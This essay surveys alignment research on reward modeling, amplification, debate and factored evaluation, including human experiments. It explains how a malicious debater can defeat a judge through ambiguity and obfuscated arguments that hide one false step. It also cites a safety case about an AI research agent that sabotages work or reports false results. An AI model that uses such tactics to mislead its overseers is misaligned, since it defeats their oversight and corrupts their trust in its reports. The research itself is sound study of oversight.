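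Shah's remaining doubt was about reward functions, which he found unintuitive for people to work with. He suspected that if agents could understand natural language, he would not want to turn instructions into a reward function and then optimise it. Leike and colleagues also wanted to use natural language, but to give feedback to a reward model. Shah did see practical advantages in separating what to do from how to do it, such as letting developers plug in better learning algorithms as they appear. Overall he was "a bit less optimistic" about the proposal, and hoped future work would prove him wrong.

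In 2019, Leike explained on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* why he chose this direction. According to the summary in AN #79, he started out in theory, then came to see deep reinforcement learning as a plausible path to general AI after successes such as AlphaZero. He now looked for alignment techniques that fit closely with current methods and could scale to general AI and beyond. This explains why he stayed with reward functions, which reinforcement learning already uses, despite doubts like Shah's.

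### Was it a new idea?

Below Vika's announcement, Wei Dai asked whether DeepMind's agenda was just a subset of Christiano's approach, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively as one version of it. Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind apparently had no separate approach whose chances of success didn't depend on the same assumptions.

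Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". While developing the idea, his team had thought of amplification more narrowly, as what their paper calls imitating expert reasoning. The term now seemed to him to cover debate, factored cognition and even AlphaGo, and it was not obvious to him what it excluded.

Christiano replied that iterated amplification is any procedure that alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by splitting up tasks, and training a fast agent to match the result. Recursive reward modeling fits this description, but he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate doesn't fit directly, although he and Irving thought debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail. He had meant the concept as a tool for analysis, and regretted that it might make getting credit for their ideas harder for others.

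Dai was right about the overlap, and Leike and colleagues had called their method an instance of iterated amplification. The main difference from the 2018 experiments is that recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation. A commenter asked how 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 would work in Leike's scheme, with one agent handing out the smaller sums. Leike answered that this was a case of imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, one agent proposes a whole plan $x$, a second points out its largest weakness $y$, and the user judges the plan in light of that weakness. The first agent succeeds if its plan passes whatever the objection. Written as $\exists x\, \forall y\, \varphi(x,y)$, this condition has the same form as a short debate.

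Dai also worried that people's judgement is trustworthy only in familiar circumstances, which a powerful AI system could quickly change. This worry applies to every proposal that relies on human judgement. Leike agreed that it was important but said it was outside the agenda's scope, which was aligning one agent to one user. Dai replied that if the user's judgement fails in new situations, it is hard even to say what being aligned to that user means.

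### Combining the proposals

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, later combined amplification and debate in a single algorithm, which Shah summarised in AN #86. In distillation by imitation, a model that can't copy its target perfectly has to make some errors, and imitation doesn't necessarily favour harmless ones. Hubinger's algorithm addresses this weakness. The amplified system answers questions by holding a debate, and the new model learns partly by imitating that system and partly from a reward of +1 for winning a debate and −1 for losing. Shah thought the algorithm reasonable to study but suspected that a simpler one without debate would have the same advantages.

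Shah devoted AN #81 to universality, a property that both amplification and debate seem to need. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. He calls a question-answering system universal, roughly, if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If HCH isn't universal, a model in training could have information that its overseers can't discover by asking one another questions, however many overseers there are. Shah's hope that a slightly smarter overseer would be enough depended on ruling this out.

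The title of *Alignment Newsletter* #102 refers to "full proposals for AI alignment", eleven plans that Hubinger collected and assessed on two safety questions and two practical ones. The safety questions were whether the ideal model for the training objective would be aligned and whether training would actually produce such a model. The practical questions were whether training is efficient enough to compete and whether the resulting system performs well enough. Several of the plans pair a form of amplification with a separate safeguard, such as inspecting the model during training or searching for situations in which it would behave badly. Amplification mainly addresses the first safety question by supplying a better training signal, but a model can do well on a good signal while learning something else.

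### AI-assisted evaluation in training today

By 2025 and 2026, AI systems were commonly used as graders in training language models. When Kenton and colleagues trained models to debate, the critic had the role that Leike had described to the commenter, but a smaller model replaced the user. Christiano had already allowed for this in the exchange with Leike, writing that the human "isn't really an essential part" and that amplification might start instead from some simple, trustworthy core of reasoning.

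The help in that experiment was also only one or two levels deep, whereas in the 2018 agenda, each agent in a long chain would be trained to help evaluate the next. If the conditions Elasky and colleagues found for a useful critic hold generally, every link in the chain would need an assistant more accurate than the judge and a judge who checks the assistant's claims.

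## What did experiments with people show about debate and factored cognition?

In 2019 OpenAI and Ought tested debate and factored cognition with people in place of language models, which were still too weak for either. AN #86 covered both sets of experiments in February 2020, and they left Shah more optimistic about debate. In January 2021, AN #132 reported that the debate experiments had found a problem nobody knew how to fix.

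### Debating physics puzzles

OpenAI ran debates between people to test whether some set of rules would let a layperson get honest answers from a human expert. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to a company paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which gives her little reason to get them right. Similar rules to those that solve this problem might help train an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. If no such rules exist, training that system from human judgements will probably fail too.

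The debaters argued about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). As in the digit experiment, one debater was honest and the other malicious. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It set the bar that high because a small statistical edge would not show that honesty had a systematic advantage.

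Debates in free text fell far short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The malicious debater could avoid questions. When asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, one asked what "varying" meant and then asked a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their best points.

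A malicious debater who spoke first could also break the problem down in the wrong way but make only true statements within that breakdown. The honest debater then had no false statement to attack and had to persuade the judge that the whole approach was misguided.

Under the new rules, both debaters wrote at the same time. Each gave an answer with a few supporting claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. This continued until the debate reached a maximum depth or no challenged objections remained. The judge decided who had won the last round, which was about a very narrow claim, and the winner of that round won the whole debate. The team let the malicious debater choose which objection to pursue, so that the rules had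 to work in an unfavourable case.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrow claims depend heavily on exact wording, and the malicious debater learned to exploit this. In the Alignment Newsletter's example, the malicious debater claims that there are 5 primes between 0 and 10, when there are only 4, and supports this by saying that there are 3 between 0 and 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. The malicious debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest debater challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if the honest debater challenges the second. Each list is right on some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice.

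An honest debater could ask what "between" means at the start, but a physics debate has too many ambiguous words to clear up in advance. In one debate, the malicious debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but water would spill over only if the total displacement rose. The malicious debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

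The fix was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a claim, and quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. In the primes example, the honest debater asks whether each range includes 5. If only the first does, the second statement is false, and if both do, the two numbers can't simply be added. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

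Because people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, which required some good faith from both sides. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. They had not yet tried this version when they published.

In the complexity analogy from 2018, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so a solution may be exponentially long. Ordinary debate fails when an argument depends on an object too large to describe in the transcript, because the malicious debater can keep changing what the description refers to. Cross-examination in effect commits the malicious debater to one version of the object, since the honest debater can question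 a copy of their opponent about any detail. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Shah wrote in AN #86 that he enjoyed the work a lot. He found the problems crisp and thought there were good arguments that the solutions solved them. The examples made him more optimistic about debate, mostly because he had a "felt sense" that the results were approaching the theoretical ideal, and because even a messy problem like ambiguity might have a reasonable solution.

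This optimism was about the research process. The team was still testing its rules mostly on itself, because the rules had "a lot of easy-to-find failures to work through", and it had not yet run a large test against the 90% target. Shah's summary also mentioned an unsolved problem. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, had played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the malicious side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the mistake.

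### Ought's test with film reviews

Ought's experiments tested factored cognition without any debate over a whole transcript. The newsletter had covered the idea in AN #36, when Ought's 2018 talk *Factored Cognition* appeared in Christiano's sequence on amplification. Ought hoped that machine learning could one day help with open-ended questions, which have no simple measure of a good answer. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gave the example "Should I get this medical procedure?" in a later talk.

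By August 2019 (AN #62), Ought had moved from splitting up the work to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work, known as factored evaluation. Shah found the switch interesting but wasn't sure what difference it made for alignment. He thought the switch would be useful if training a model on an evaluation signal worked much better than training it by imitation. But a model that evaluates answers still needs another model to produce them, or has to learn both skills.

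Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the other experiment in AN #86. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a tree of supporting subclaims, each backed by short quotes from the review. A second expert chose quotes to rebut it.

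Each judge saw only part of the tree, and none saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim and the quotes for and against it. At least four people rated each step. If their combined rating for any step was too low, the main claim counted as false. This rule makes sense when accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, but it lets one confused group of judges cause a sound argument to be rejected.

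At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it, and at depth 2 the argument had subclaims as well. Ought chose the cutoffs for each depth separately, after seeing the data. It aimed to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
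| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges at depth 0 were at chance, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, so the 55% in the table shows how much tuning alone can add. The depth-2 figure also depended on an extreme rule that rejected a step if roughly its lowest rating was below 23%. Three other settings gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step, and it could not say whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. That is the most important comparison for factored cognition, because the hope is that deeper trees let people judge harder claims.

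Judges accepted many false claims because the rebuttal could contain only quotes, up to 200 characters in total. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotes describing "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered across the review. Another argument used quotes to show that the reviewer was glad a film banned in China had spread abroad, but added without evidence that this was because of its political statement. The judges didn't notice that the review never gave this reason, and a rebuttal made only of quotes couldn't show that it was missing.

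True claims were rejected mostly when their support was indirect. For example, a reviewer can spend a paragraph making a film sound good without ever stating that it is. Ought's detailed analysis included twelve rejected true claims, and the experts' own mistakes also contributed to eight of those rejections.

The newsletter reported the tuning and most of these errors but not the disagreement among judges. It suggested combining several judgements as a possible improvement, although Ought had already done so for every step. Shah advised readers not to "read too much into" the low accuracy at depth 2, because it might be specific to film reviews, and accuracy might be higher on questions with clearer answers.

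Some of the errors fit his explanation, since irony and tone are harder to quote than a fact about physics. The unnoticed leap in the argument about China doesn't fit it, because people miss gaps in arguments on any subject. The claims should also have suited the method, because the Ought employees who wrote them knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to pick claims that worked well with depth-2 trees.

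Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results "do not seem very conclusive", and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had discussed. He and Shah could both be right, because a weak result in one awkward setting is poor evidence for or against factored cognition. Only more experiments could have settled the question.

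Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, at first a tool for making forecasts that rely on human judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches" that AI systems would probably need to exceed human performance at such forecasts. Elicit later became a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, and Ought described its design as "an implementation of factored cognition" because people could supervise the steps of its reasoning. By then language models did the small pieces of work, so Elicit was not the follow-up with human judges that Dai had asked about.

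### Obfuscated arguments

The more serious difficulty arose with physics puzzles, even though they have the clear answers that Shah thought might help. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a malicious debater can often make a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. Researchers had raised this possibility years earlier, but the new finding was that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language for every physics question the team was studying.

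Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Suppose the debate is about whether it has smaller prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does by using a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors, along with a proof that the test works. The malicious debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it.

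At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they could reliably tell for any $X$, they could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and cryptographers chose factoring because it is hard. The malicious debater can say that the honest proof also contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. In physics, the honest and malicious arguments looked more alike.

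A malicious debater can produce such arguments almost mechanically. To defend a false claim $F$, they pick a statement $A$ that seems equally likely to be true or false, and assert both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Exactly one of these is false, because $A \Rightarrow F$ is false if $A$ is true, and true if $A$ is false. They then defend each assertion with two more made in a similar way. Each round doubles the number of steps, so after seven rounds there are 128, and still only one is false.

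If a 100-step argument has one false step, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. In a sound argument, the judge would never find a false step. A judge who began with even odds should therefore be only about 53% confident in the argument after ten successful checks. The honest debater can add that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a malicious debater can say the same of a sound argument of the same length.

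A rule against long arguments would have excluded honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano's partial argument trees for correct answers had around 30 claims when less than half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims for the honest side to win. Experts often know an answer through concepts and habits built up over many problems. Turning that knowledge into steps a layperson can check may produce an argument the expert never used and can't easily defend.

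The problem undoes much of what cross-examination had gained in theory. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the judge may use random numbers to check a proof. The proof could still be much longer than a person can read, because a model trained to imitate human judgement could check each step. But the debaters would have to be able to write it out in full, whereas the original hope was to explore only a few branches of an argument far too large to write out.

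It is less certain how hard the errors are to find. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find them in the transcripts and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, explained the problem accurately and noted that it also affects iterated amplification. A person using amplification might split a question into pieces that the model can't answer correctly, and nobody could tell without examining the whole tree of questions. Shah wasn't sure whether this would happen in practice. He thought researchers should be able to address it with "whatever techniques we use for robustness", but he was "very confused about this interaction" and wanted more work on it.

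Someone replying under the original post asked him for details. Robustness techniques often involve finding inputs on which a model fails and training it to do better on them. With an obfuscated argument, the overseers may not be able to tell that the model has failed, so it isn't obvious what the training would correct.

### Later attempts at a solution

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires anyone to find the false step. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the 100-step argument, the estimator can rate every step as slightly doubtful, and a prover who doesn't know where the error is has no good way to show that any estimate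 is wrong.

They proved that an honest player can win with computing power comparable to the opponent's if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. A long chain in which every step must hold is not stable. If 100 independent steps are each 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each is 99% likely, that drops to about 37%.

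One objection on the Alignment Forum was that the result should not much change people's views of the problem. The 2020 post had already made an exception for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws, and the stability condition is similar. The new protocol is progress because it offers a way to judge such arguments with realistic debaters, but it is still unknown whether the important questions have stable arguments.

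The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 safety case sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The case for trusting the agent has four parts: it has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors. The second part may fail because an agent could become very good at debate by making obfuscated arguments.

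The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues did not directly test the problem of obfuscated arguments, because its critic could read the whole solution. Such arguments are most dangerous when they are too large for either debater to check in full.
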